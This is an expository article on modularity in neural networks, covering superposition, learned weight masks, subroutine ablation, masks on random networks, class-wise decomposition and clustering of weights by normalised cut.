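# Finding, adding and training modular structure in neural networks

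## What a module is and why networks lack obvious ones

A neural network is modular to the degree that it divides into modules, which are parts that each do an identifiable job and depend only weakly on the other parts. Most engineered things have modules. For example, a mechanic can point to a car's brakes, test them on their own and replace them without touching the engine. The networks behind present-day language models and image classifiers have no obvious modules after training. For decades researchers have tried to find or create them by searching trained networks, attaching new modules, changing training so that modules form, or rewriting the trained weights as a sum of pieces.

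### How training leaves the parts unlabelled

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which holds a number, its activation, that depends on the network's input. A neuron computes its activation by multiplying each number in the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adding up the results and applying a fixed function to the total. One common function, the ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, which also have attention heads that carry information from one token to another. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all weights are nonzero, so almost any neuron can influence almost any neuron in the next layer.

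Training starts from random weights. The programmer picks a number, called the random seed, that fixes these starting values and usually the order of the training examples, so the same training procedure with a new seed ends in different weights. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error on that batch. It then applies gradient descent, which replaces each weight w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats these steps with the next batch.

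This rule doesn't refer to parts of the network. If a batch holds a French sentence, a sum and a few lines of code, the errors on all three are combined into one loss, and every weight is adjusted to reduce it. A network that does arithmetic in one place and a network that spreads it over every layer get the same loss if their outputs agree. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but need not understand the mechanisms it produces.

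Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to treat neurons, attention heads or layers as modules, and conclude that none of these units divides a network well. Single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, while layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. A neuron's position in its layer doesn't help identify modules either, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Neuron 17 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the next.

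### Why features share neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the fact that a passage mentions a city. A network would be easy to read if each neuron represented one feature, but a neuron usually responds to several. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

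In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can come to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a very small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU to filter the output. When all the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

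Sharing dimensions causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. It registers at about −0.81 on the two far corners, and the ReLU sets those values to zero. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active together, so the remaining interference does little harm. Larger spaces have room for many more features than two dimensions do, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

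Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the toy model suggests. *Representational Capacity*, a 2026 study of how many features a transformer can hold, cites as direct evidence the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with far fewer dimensions than features. But the extraction tool, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and its builders choose the size of the dictionary. It is well documented that features share neurons, but the cause is less well established. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. They note that tools like sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that neurons can become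 polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

### Structure, function and the gap between them

The word "module" often has one of two meanings. A structural module is a group of neurons connected more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part identified by the job it does, whatever its wiring. Researchers usually test function by ablation, in which they switch a part off, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see which tasks the network then does worse. The strongest result is a double dissociation, in which removing one part impairs one task but not a second, while removing another part impairs the second but not the first.

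Dividing a network into separate parts does not guarantee that each part will do a separate job. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network of two densely connected halves, each with 100 neurons, and varied the number of connections between them. Each half receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must name the digit given to one particular half if both digits are odd or both are even, and the digit given to the other half otherwise. The sensible division of labour is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

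Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with Q, a standard score for how much more often connections fall inside groups than they would by chance. For this network Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist. Q runs from 0 when every cross-connection is present to 0.5 when there are none. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of three measures, specialisation began to appear only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections present. In a later version with 25 neurons in each half, specialisation was again only weak at Q above 0.4 (Béna and Goodman, 2025, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*). These are toy networks, but each half saw only its own digit, which should have made specialisation easy.

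A network can also have functional modules without structural ones. Suppose a network must deliver two numbers, a and b, to separate outputs, and its two hidden neurons hold a + b and a − b. Half their sum is a and half their difference is b, so both outputs are correct, but every weight is nonzero and each neuron contributes to both outputs. Setting either neuron to zero spoils both outputs. However, removing the sum of the two neurons while keeping their difference destroys a and leaves b intact. The two jobs are therefore separable, even though neither belongs to a single neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often mistaken a lack of specialised neurons for a lack of modular computation. They also distinguish modularity from superposition, which concerns how features share space, not whether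 one computation can fail while another survives.

Specialisation and reuse also matter for modules. A network specialises when different parts do different jobs, and it reuses a part when that part does the same job wherever the job arises. A network can have one property without the other. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that ordinary networks tend to specialise but not to reuse parts, and will learn the same addition twice, in separate weights, when the numbers arrive at separate inputs.

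A trained network lacks obvious modules, but it may still have modules. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the best reason not to assume it has none. They took six ordinary language models and 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), and found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was much smaller for social reasoning, at 7.9% against 2.0%.

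Nobody had built those divisions into the models. But Han and colleagues chose the tasks and the four domains, and they looked only at the most important neurons for each task. Grouping the tasks automatically by shared neurons nearly reproduced the four domains, which makes the result less likely to be a product of the labels.

Many researchers work at a smaller scale and look for the circuit behind one behaviour. A circuit is a small subnetwork proposed as the explanation of that behaviour, and a subnetwork is what remains of a network when some weights or neurons are removed or fixed at a set value. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and whose edges are the routes by which information passes between them. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that together let a model pick up a pattern from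 its prompt. A circuit explains a behaviour only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the extracted part works as it does inside the full network. It may also be incomplete, because the network may produce the same answer by other routes.

### What people hope to gain

Researchers hope that modules would make networks easier to interpret and repair. No one can hold billions of weights in mind, but a person might understand a module with one job and few connections, then move on to the next. If a fault or an unwanted skill sits in one place, an engineer could fix it or remove it and leave the rest alone. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) borrows a list of such operations from engineering, including splitting a problem, substituting a better part, excluding an unneeded one and porting a part to a new system.

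Modules might also reduce interference between tasks. When a dense network learns something new, gradient descent changes weights that older skills depend on, and those skills can degrade. Keeping skills in separate weights would protect them. A network with distinct parts for different skills might also combine them in ways that did not appear in training, much as a speaker makes new sentences from known words.

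How much of this a given module provides has to be tested. Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism, even with good causal evidence, does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. Much of the evidence for recombination comes from systems whose designers built the modules in from the start.

### A word without an agreed definition

In *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), the broadest survey of the subject, Sun and Guyon report that no definition of modularity is generally accepted. They plausibly explain that the word implies several properties, since modules may be autonomous, specialised, reusable, replaceable or easy to combine, and authors tend to keep one or two of these and call the result modular. Sun and Guyon settle on what all the uses share, that a modular thing can be broken down into smaller things. This definition covers every use but is very permissive.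 A single layer counts as a module, and so does a whole network inside a larger system. Defining a module by an identifiable job and weak dependence on other parts is narrower, and keeps specialisation and autonomy.

Sun and Guyon distinguish three kinds of modularity. Data modularity is the presence of groups within a dataset. Task modularity is the division of a goal into sub-goals, which may be pursued in parallel or in sequence. Model modularity is the division of the network itself into parts. They think a model's parts may to some extent reflect the parts of its task, but consider it unclear whether groups in the data correspond to parts of the model.

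Sun and Guyon also distinguish between intrinsic and imposed modularity in data. Intrinsic modularity is already present when the user receives the dataset, as with class labels or the time and place of each photo. Imposed modularity is added by the user, for example by splitting the data into batches or ordering it from easy to hard. They do not extend this distinction to networks, but they make a related remark in their conclusion, that some kinds of modularity come as a prior and others as a posterior. Here a prior is structure that a designer puts in before training, and a posterior is structure that someone finds afterwards.

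### Two questions for every approach

The first question is how much of a network's structure people supply, which applies the distinction between intrinsic and imposed to networks. People rarely supply all of it or none of it. An engineer may fix the number of modules without assigning their jobs, or assign the jobs and let training find the weights. Even a search for modules in a trained network starts with someone choosing tasks, as in Han and colleagues' work.

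The second question is whether the modules are stable, that is, whether the same ones turn up again when any of five things changes.

- The run. Researchers repeat the same search on the same network and data with a new random seed. *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 study of image models, does this and compares every pair of results.
- The data sample. The search uses a fresh draw of examples of the same kind. Reports can blur this with the first case: in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a 2026 study of how analysts' choices affect circuits, the "seed" selects the prompts.
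- The trained network. Someone trains a second network, perhaps with nothing new but the seed, and searches that. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the view that separate models arrive at similar computational patterns, and less for the view that their internal representations match.
- The method's settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* lists the method of ablation, the score, the cut-off for size and the level of detail among the choices an analyst must make, all with published precedents.
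- The inputs. The examples change in kind, for instance through paraphrase. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study of input variation, separates connections that recur across its groups of inputs from connections specific to some of them.

A module can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "stable" means little without specifying what was varied. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that circuits changed under nearly every variation tested.

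Two modules can be compared by measuring how much they overlap. Let A and B be the sets of weights in the two modules. Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one module. Intersection over minimum is |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), the number of shared weights divided by the size of the smaller module. Both measures are 0 when the modules share no weights and 1 when they are identical.

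Two modules of 100 and 380 weights that share 80 cover 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 weights together, so the first measure gives 80/400 = 0.2. The second gives 80/100 = 0.8. Both values are correct, because most of the combined weights belong to only one module, while most of the small module lies inside the large one. With sizes this unequal, the first measure could never exceed 100/380, or about 0.26, even if the large module contained all of the small one. The second has the opposite weakness, since a "module" made up of the entire network would score 1 against any other. *Circuit Condensation*, a 2026 study of ways to concentrate a behaviour in fewer components, reports both measures partly for this reason. On one task, circuits from different seeds scored 0.53 on the first measure and 0.93 on the second.

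Sets of weights can also overlap by chance. Random sets of 100 and 380 weights from a network of 1,000 would share 38 on average, which gives about 0.38 on the second measure. From a network of a million, they would share almost none. An overlap score should therefore be compared with the score for random sets of the same sizes.

Neither measure can directly compare separately trained networks, because their neurons and weights have no common numbering. Han and colleagues instead checked whether pairs of tasks that share many neurons in one model also share many in another. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.70, which is evidence that the division of labour recurs, though not that any particular group of neurons does.

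## Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás and colleagues examined the individual weights of trained networks and concluded that ordinary networks specialise but don't reuse their parts. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and learns a mask, a list of zeros and ones that determines which weights to keep. The kept weights form a subnetwork. If that subnetwork can still do a chosen subtask, it may be the module that does the subtask in the full network.

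Earlier searches for modules grouped neurons. Csordás and colleagues looked for groups of weights instead, because a neuron may do little more than pass signals along. Two computations can share a neuron but use different incoming and outgoing weights.

### From a subtask to a mask

The researchers train a network on a full task until it makes almost no errors, then freeze its weights. They choose a subtask, usually a subset of the original training examples, such as the additions from a network that has learned both to add and to multiply. Each weight wᵢ gets an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

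σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each lᵢ starts at about 2.2, so each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept.

Multiplying each weight by its probability would be simpler, but it would let the procedure shrink weights by any amount and so change what the network computes. The mask must therefore keep a weight whole or drop it. To make that choice, the computer draws two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, evenly from between 0 and 1, and calculates

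sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

This formula, the Gumbel-Sigmoid, adds noise to lᵢ and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply it squashes, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1. The weight stays in if sᵢ is above 0.5, which happens when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power e^(lᵢ). Averaged over U₂, the probability of this is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(lᵢ)), which equals σ(lᵢ), the intended probability, whatever the temperature.

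Gradient descent can't work through a yes-or-no choice, because a tiny change in lᵢ almost never flips the answer and the slope is therefore zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this:

bᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]stop + sᵢ

Here 1(sᵢ > 0.5) equals 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" makes the computer treat the bracket as a constant when calculating slopes. The two copies of sᵢ cancel, so bᵢ is always 0 or 1. But only the last sᵢ contributes to the slopes, and it changes smoothly with lᵢ. The network then runs on the subtask with wᵢbᵢ in place of each wᵢ.

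The loss described so far does not discourage keeping a weight that is harmless but unneeded, so Csordás and colleagues add a penalty, α Σ lᵢ. The penalty pushes every lᵢ down equally, and lᵢ stays high only if removing the weight would make the network worse at the subtask. The final mask keeps the weights with σ(lᵢ) above 0.5. Most of these probabilities end up near 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little.

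If the kept weights do the subtask well on their own, they are sufficient for it. To see what else depends on them, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, removing those weights and keeping the rest. If the removed weights are a separate module, the remaining network should fail at the subtask but still do everything else.

### Two additions, learned twice

Csordás and colleagues tested specialisation in an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The networks learned to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between.

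Another experiment tested whether a network would reuse the same weights for the same operation. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, but a single adder could have computed both. The table gives the accuracy after Csordás and colleagues inverted each mask. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that job | Accuracy on the other job |
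|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% |

The networks used almost completely separate weights for two copies of the same operation but shared weights between two different operations, whereas an engineer would have reused weights for the same operation and separated the different ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

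Csordás and colleagues have much better evidence against reuse than for specialisation. The addition mask alone gave perfect addition and no correct multiplication, and the multiplication mask did the reverse, so each operation has a subnetwork that can't do the other. But neither operation worked well once the other's weights were removed, and the researchers call the separation limited. The feedforward network with the addition mask also kept adding when the input specified multiplication, which shows that it had lost the ability to select an operation, not that it contained a separate module for addition.

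Csordás and colleagues checked whether the double-addition result arose only because their method couldn't detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the middle layers could no longer distinguish the two. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in those layers.

In a further test, Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the middle layers and left the input and output layers whole. The networks still scored around 90% on both sums, including the one whose middle-layer weights had been removed. They seem to have had other weights that could do the same addition. A mask may therefore find only one of several sufficient sets of weights, and removing that set does not always remove the skill.

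### From digits to commands and photographs

The same lack of reuse appeared in networks that learned tasks one after another. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset after a different fixed scrambling of the pixels. After each task, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights it used and left the rest free for the next. They gave every task a new first layer, which could in principle undo the scrambling and pass normal-looking digits to the existing later layers. With ideal reuse, the tasks would have shared 100% of the weights in those later layers, but they shared less than 20% until the networks ran out of free weights. Sharing rose when the researchers gave the old weights a much higher initial chance of selection than the free ones, but this requires knowing in advance what the tasks have in common.

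SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", tests whether a network can follow familiar words in new combinations. Networks often fail at this. One possible explanation is that their training data never showed that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. Csordás and colleagues therefore first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands. They then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself, and tested the resulting subnetworks on the commands left out, where accuracy fell steeply. The mask trained on the "jump" set removed almost half of the LSTM's last-layer weights that produce the output "JUMP".

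A similar test used school mathematics problems, including sorting, differentiation and linear equations. A transformer trained on all difficulty levels did worse on hard problems after a mask kept only the weights needed for easy ones. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. I find this inference less convincing than the double-addition result, because the penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that fits the restricted examples. That subnetwork could be a shortcut that the full network doesn't rely on, and a general rule may need some weights that those examples don't require.

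Image classifiers gave the clearest sign of specialised weights. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine classes at a time. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. However, the mask training itself may cause some of the drop. When the training examples include no aeroplanes, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing any weight that favours it lowers the training loss.

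### Why reuse may be hard to learn

To use one adder for both sums, a network has to route either pair of numbers to the adder and the result to the correct output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks find this routing difficult. They can move data only through their weights, which also transform it. The two pairs have to reach the adder in the same format, but training doesn't favour a common format when a second adder would reduce the loss just as well. The copied-weights check fits this explanation, because one set of middle layers could handle both sums once the researchers had fixed the routing by hand.

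Attention solves only part of the problem. A transformer layer can use the same weights to compute a × b and c × d at the same time. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Later evidence from language models complicates the claim that sharing depends on inputs and outputs. Han and colleagues used only tasks with text inputs and outputs, yet the overlap in neurons still depended on the kind of task.

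### What the analyst supplies

A mask shows only which weights a network needs for a subtask the analyst has chosen, and the network may have divisions that no chosen subtask would reveal.

The analyst also sets the penalty strength, α. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the subtask doesn't need, and separate modules appear to overlap. If it is too high, the mask drops essential weights. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task and raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it until the network is back above, for example, 95% of its original accuracy. The exact value had little effect on the amount of sharing, but the size of the network mattered. Networks with little spare capacity shared more, so a small network can give a false impression of reuse.

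The masks were stable across repeated runs on the same network, the only kind of stability the appendix tests directly. Csordás and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks, picked ten random pairs of classes for each, and trained two separate masks for every pair. The two masks had an average intersection over union of 93.26%. This does not show whether another trained network would divide its work in the same way. The networks also did not use dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training and encourages spare copies.

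### Removing one subroutine and sparing another

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to study the steps inside a single task. In one example, a network is given four images and has to pick the odd one out. Three show a shape that is inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks one or both conditions. The network could learn the combination as a whole, or it could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers. Lepori and colleagues call each of these checks a subroutine.

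They trained a mask for each subroutine without random draws, multiplying each weight by σ(βsᵢ), where sᵢ is adjustable, and raising β during training until these multipliers became zeros and ones. They then measured accuracy on odd images that broke only that subroutine's condition and on odd images that broke only the other condition. If the subroutines are separable, the kept weights should do better on their own condition, and the network without those weights should do better on the other one.

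Many of the networks behaved this way. Lepori and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a task that combined "inside" with the number of shapes. Removing either subroutine damaged it more than the other. When the task combined "touching" with number, "touching" was fairly separate, but "number" seemed to be spread more widely. BERT-Small, a four-layer language model trained to check whether subjects and verbs were singular or plural, also had separable parts. Pretraining on general text made these parts more consistent, but pretraining did not have this effect in the image models.

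Lepori and colleagues tested only specialisation, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that networks fail to reuse parts. Their design couldn't have tested reuse, because it builds reuse in by having the same network process all four images in turn.

The two studies differ more on SCAN, where Csordás and colleagues found combination-specific patterns. Lepori and colleagues point out that nobody in that study looked for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". Finding one that worked with every verb would weaken the claim that the network had no general rules.

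People also supplied more of the structure in this study than the summary of results suggests. Lepori and colleagues named the subroutines in advance, as they acknowledge, and tried 24 combinations of settings for each subroutine in each network. They then chose the combination that gave the largest gap between the two subroutines after ablation, considering only those whose masks reached 90% accuracy. This choice favours results that look modular, even though they made it on validation data.

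Some modules were also more stable than others. Lepori and colleagues compared three masks per subroutine in one ResNet-50. The masks' intersection over union was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every layer for "inside", but ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 for "number". Module size also differed between two ResNet-50s trained in the same way from different seeds. One used about 8 million weights for "touching" and the other about 1 million, although the search over settings had also started their masks at different layers.

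### Masks that build what they find

The main objection to learned masks is that they also work on untrained networks. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask, using random draws much like those that Csordás and colleagues later used. The masked networks recognised up to 95.3% of MNIST digits and 65.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones raised the best scores to 97.8% and 76.3%. Training the weights of the same networks normally gave 97.7% and 78.3%. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training.

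The effect also occurs with harder images. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30% in every layer and adjusted only the scores. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that correctly classified 73.3% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. This matches the accuracy of ResNet-34, a fully trained network with 21.8 million weights.

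Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of subnetworks available. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ subnetworks. Suppose each has a tiny probability q of being close to a good trained network. The probability that none is close is then roughly (1 − q)^(2ⁿ), which approaches zero as the network gets wider because the number of subnetworks grows so fast. This calculation treats subnetworks as independent, so it is an intuition and not a proof, but the experiments support it.

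A mask that does a subtask well might therefore have created a new function from weights that do something else in the full network. Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks were already trained on tasks that included the subtask, so selecting the weights that already do it should be the easiest solution. They tested this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked half should no longer have worked with the unmasked half. Accuracy usually fell only a little, except in a large double-addition network with its early layers masked. A smaller version of that network behaved like the others. Béna and Goodman, who also measured specialisation with masks, checked that masks did substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

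Lepori and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by repeating their experiments on random networks. They again found subnetworks that could do one subroutine and not the other, so that result on its own is weak evidence of a module in a trained network. Ablating the subnetworks did reveal differences between random and trained networks. Random versions of ResNet-50 fell to chance on both subroutines, and random versions of BERT-Small often did better on the subroutine whose weights had been removed. After ablation, the trained networks differed significantly from this control on all four language subroutines, but on only three of the six in ResNet-50. The three that didn't differ significantly included both subroutines of the inside-and-touching task.

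Even this control was fairly lenient. Lepori and colleagues ran it with the settings they had selected for the trained networks, and didn't search for settings that gave the random networks a large gap. A random ResNet-50 also can't do the task, so ablation can't lower its performance much. A network trained on a different task would be a stricter control.

Mask results from before 2025 are therefore most convincing when removing the weights harms performance on one task but not another. Researchers have since used learned masks to prune neurons in language models trained to have almost all their weights at zero, though the method has other failures there. Some newer work chooses ablations adversarially, so that a module isn't accepted just because it still works under easy ones.

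### Classifiers in one-class pieces

Software engineers have made similar cuts to reuse parts of networks. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divided trained classifiers into one module per class, so that modules from different networks could be combined without retraining. For example, joining the modules for 0 to 9 from one network to those for A and B from another gives a base-12 digit classifier. To make each module, they ran training examples of one class through the network and removed connections to neurons that stayed inactive. The remaining network gave the same answer to every input, so they put back some connections that respond to other classes, then turned the result into a yes-or-no classifier. In 9 of 16 small models, the recombined modules were as accurate as the original. On four datasets of digits, letters, clothing and Japanese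 characters, models built from reused modules scored between 0.00% and 0.62% higher than models trained from scratch.

Later work extended the idea to other networks. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) applied it to image models. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a summary from Rajan's laboratory, describes a translation model that gains a language when someone adds a module. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) used learned masks to split networks into modules.

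*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) reports that a classifier masked for one class can assign every input to that class, much as the addition mask made a network add when told to multiply. To fix this, the paper adds an output layer to each module that turns the masked network's scores into a probability that the input belongs to the class.

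Researchers then began to create the modules during training. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) minimises

O = L_ce + α L_ch + β L_cp

where L_ce measures classification errors, L_ch falls when images of the same class use the same parts, and L_cp falls when images of different classes use different parts. Here α and β set the importance of the two added terms. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) pursues similar aims by shaping which neurons are active for each class. Both methods make the cuts easier, but they do so by supplying the division into classes before the network has learned anything.

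Accuracy on a test set may also be too weak a check on such modules. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that a classifier and its recombined modules can score equally well and still disagree about borderline inputs, where a small change flips the answer. They require the two to agree on these inputs, and each module to be smaller than the original and overlap little with the others. Language transformers largely met this standard. Image models often failed it, although most of the earlier successes in splitting classifiers into modules were on images.

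## Grouping neurons by their connections

Clustering a network by its weights, unlike learning a mask, does not require the analyst to pick a task first. The analyst looks for structural modules in the weights alone, without running the network on any data, and then needs further tests to find out whether each module has a distinct function.

### From a network to a graph

To cluster a network, the analyst first turns it into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node, and the absolute value of each weight becomes the strength of a link, so a weight of −1 counts the same as a weight of 1. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division of the graph into groups X₁, …, Xₖ by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

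n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ. The group's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of its neurons' total link strengths. A low n-cut means that little of each group's link strength leaves the group.

Suppose two inputs, a₁ and b₁, feed two hidden neurons, a₂ and b₂. The weights from a₁ to a₂ and from b₁ to b₂ are 3, and the two cross-weights are −1. Each neuron has links with a total strength of 4. If a₁ is grouped with a₂ and b₁ with b₂, each group has a volume of 8 and links with a total strength of 2 leave it, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping a₁ with b₂ and b₁ with a₂ gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5, which is worse.

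Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a link leaves its group, if we pick a group at random and then pick one of its neurons' links in proportion to strength. In the example, this is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Béna and Goodman used the modularity score Q, which leads to a similar conclusion. The better division has 75% of the link strength inside its groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

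Larger networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. This method starts with the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A lists the link strengths, D lists each neuron's total link strength and I is the identity matrix. It then finds the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, for a k that the analyst chooses. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to give similar numbers to strongly linked neurons. In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four neurons the same number, while the second gives +1 to a₁ and a₂ and −1 to b₁ and b₂. Each neuron's k numbers are its coordinates in k-dimensional space, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the neurons that lie close together there.

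### Trained networks against their own shuffles

Filan and colleagues' first version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), clustered small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned each network by setting weights to zero in stages until 90% were zero. They divided each pruned network's neurons into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the mix of large, small and zero weights, so if a network has a lower n-cut than all its copies, the difference is due to how its weights are arranged.

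| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST digits | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

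Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45. The shuffled copies also scored about 2.0, so much of the improvement comes from having few large weights. The arrangement of the weights adds a smaller but fairly consistent gain, except on CIFAR-10 without dropout, where five of the ten networks clustered worse than all their shuffled copies. Even at the best average score, 1.73, a link leaves its group 43% of the time. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "rather monolithic".

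The extra clustering seems to depend on learning something. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, clustered no better than their shuffles after pruning. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten clustered better than every shuffle.

The 2021 version used 12 groups and more kinds of network, and its results were less uniform. Small convolutional networks mostly did no better than their shuffles. VGG, a larger convolutional network, reliably beat its shuffles on CIFAR-10 only after both dropout and pruning. Six well-known classifiers pretrained on ImageNet each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes by very little; ResNet-50 scored 4.125 against its shuffles' average of 4.185. The results for fully connected networks held with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with two groups none of the networks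 clustered significantly better than its shuffles.

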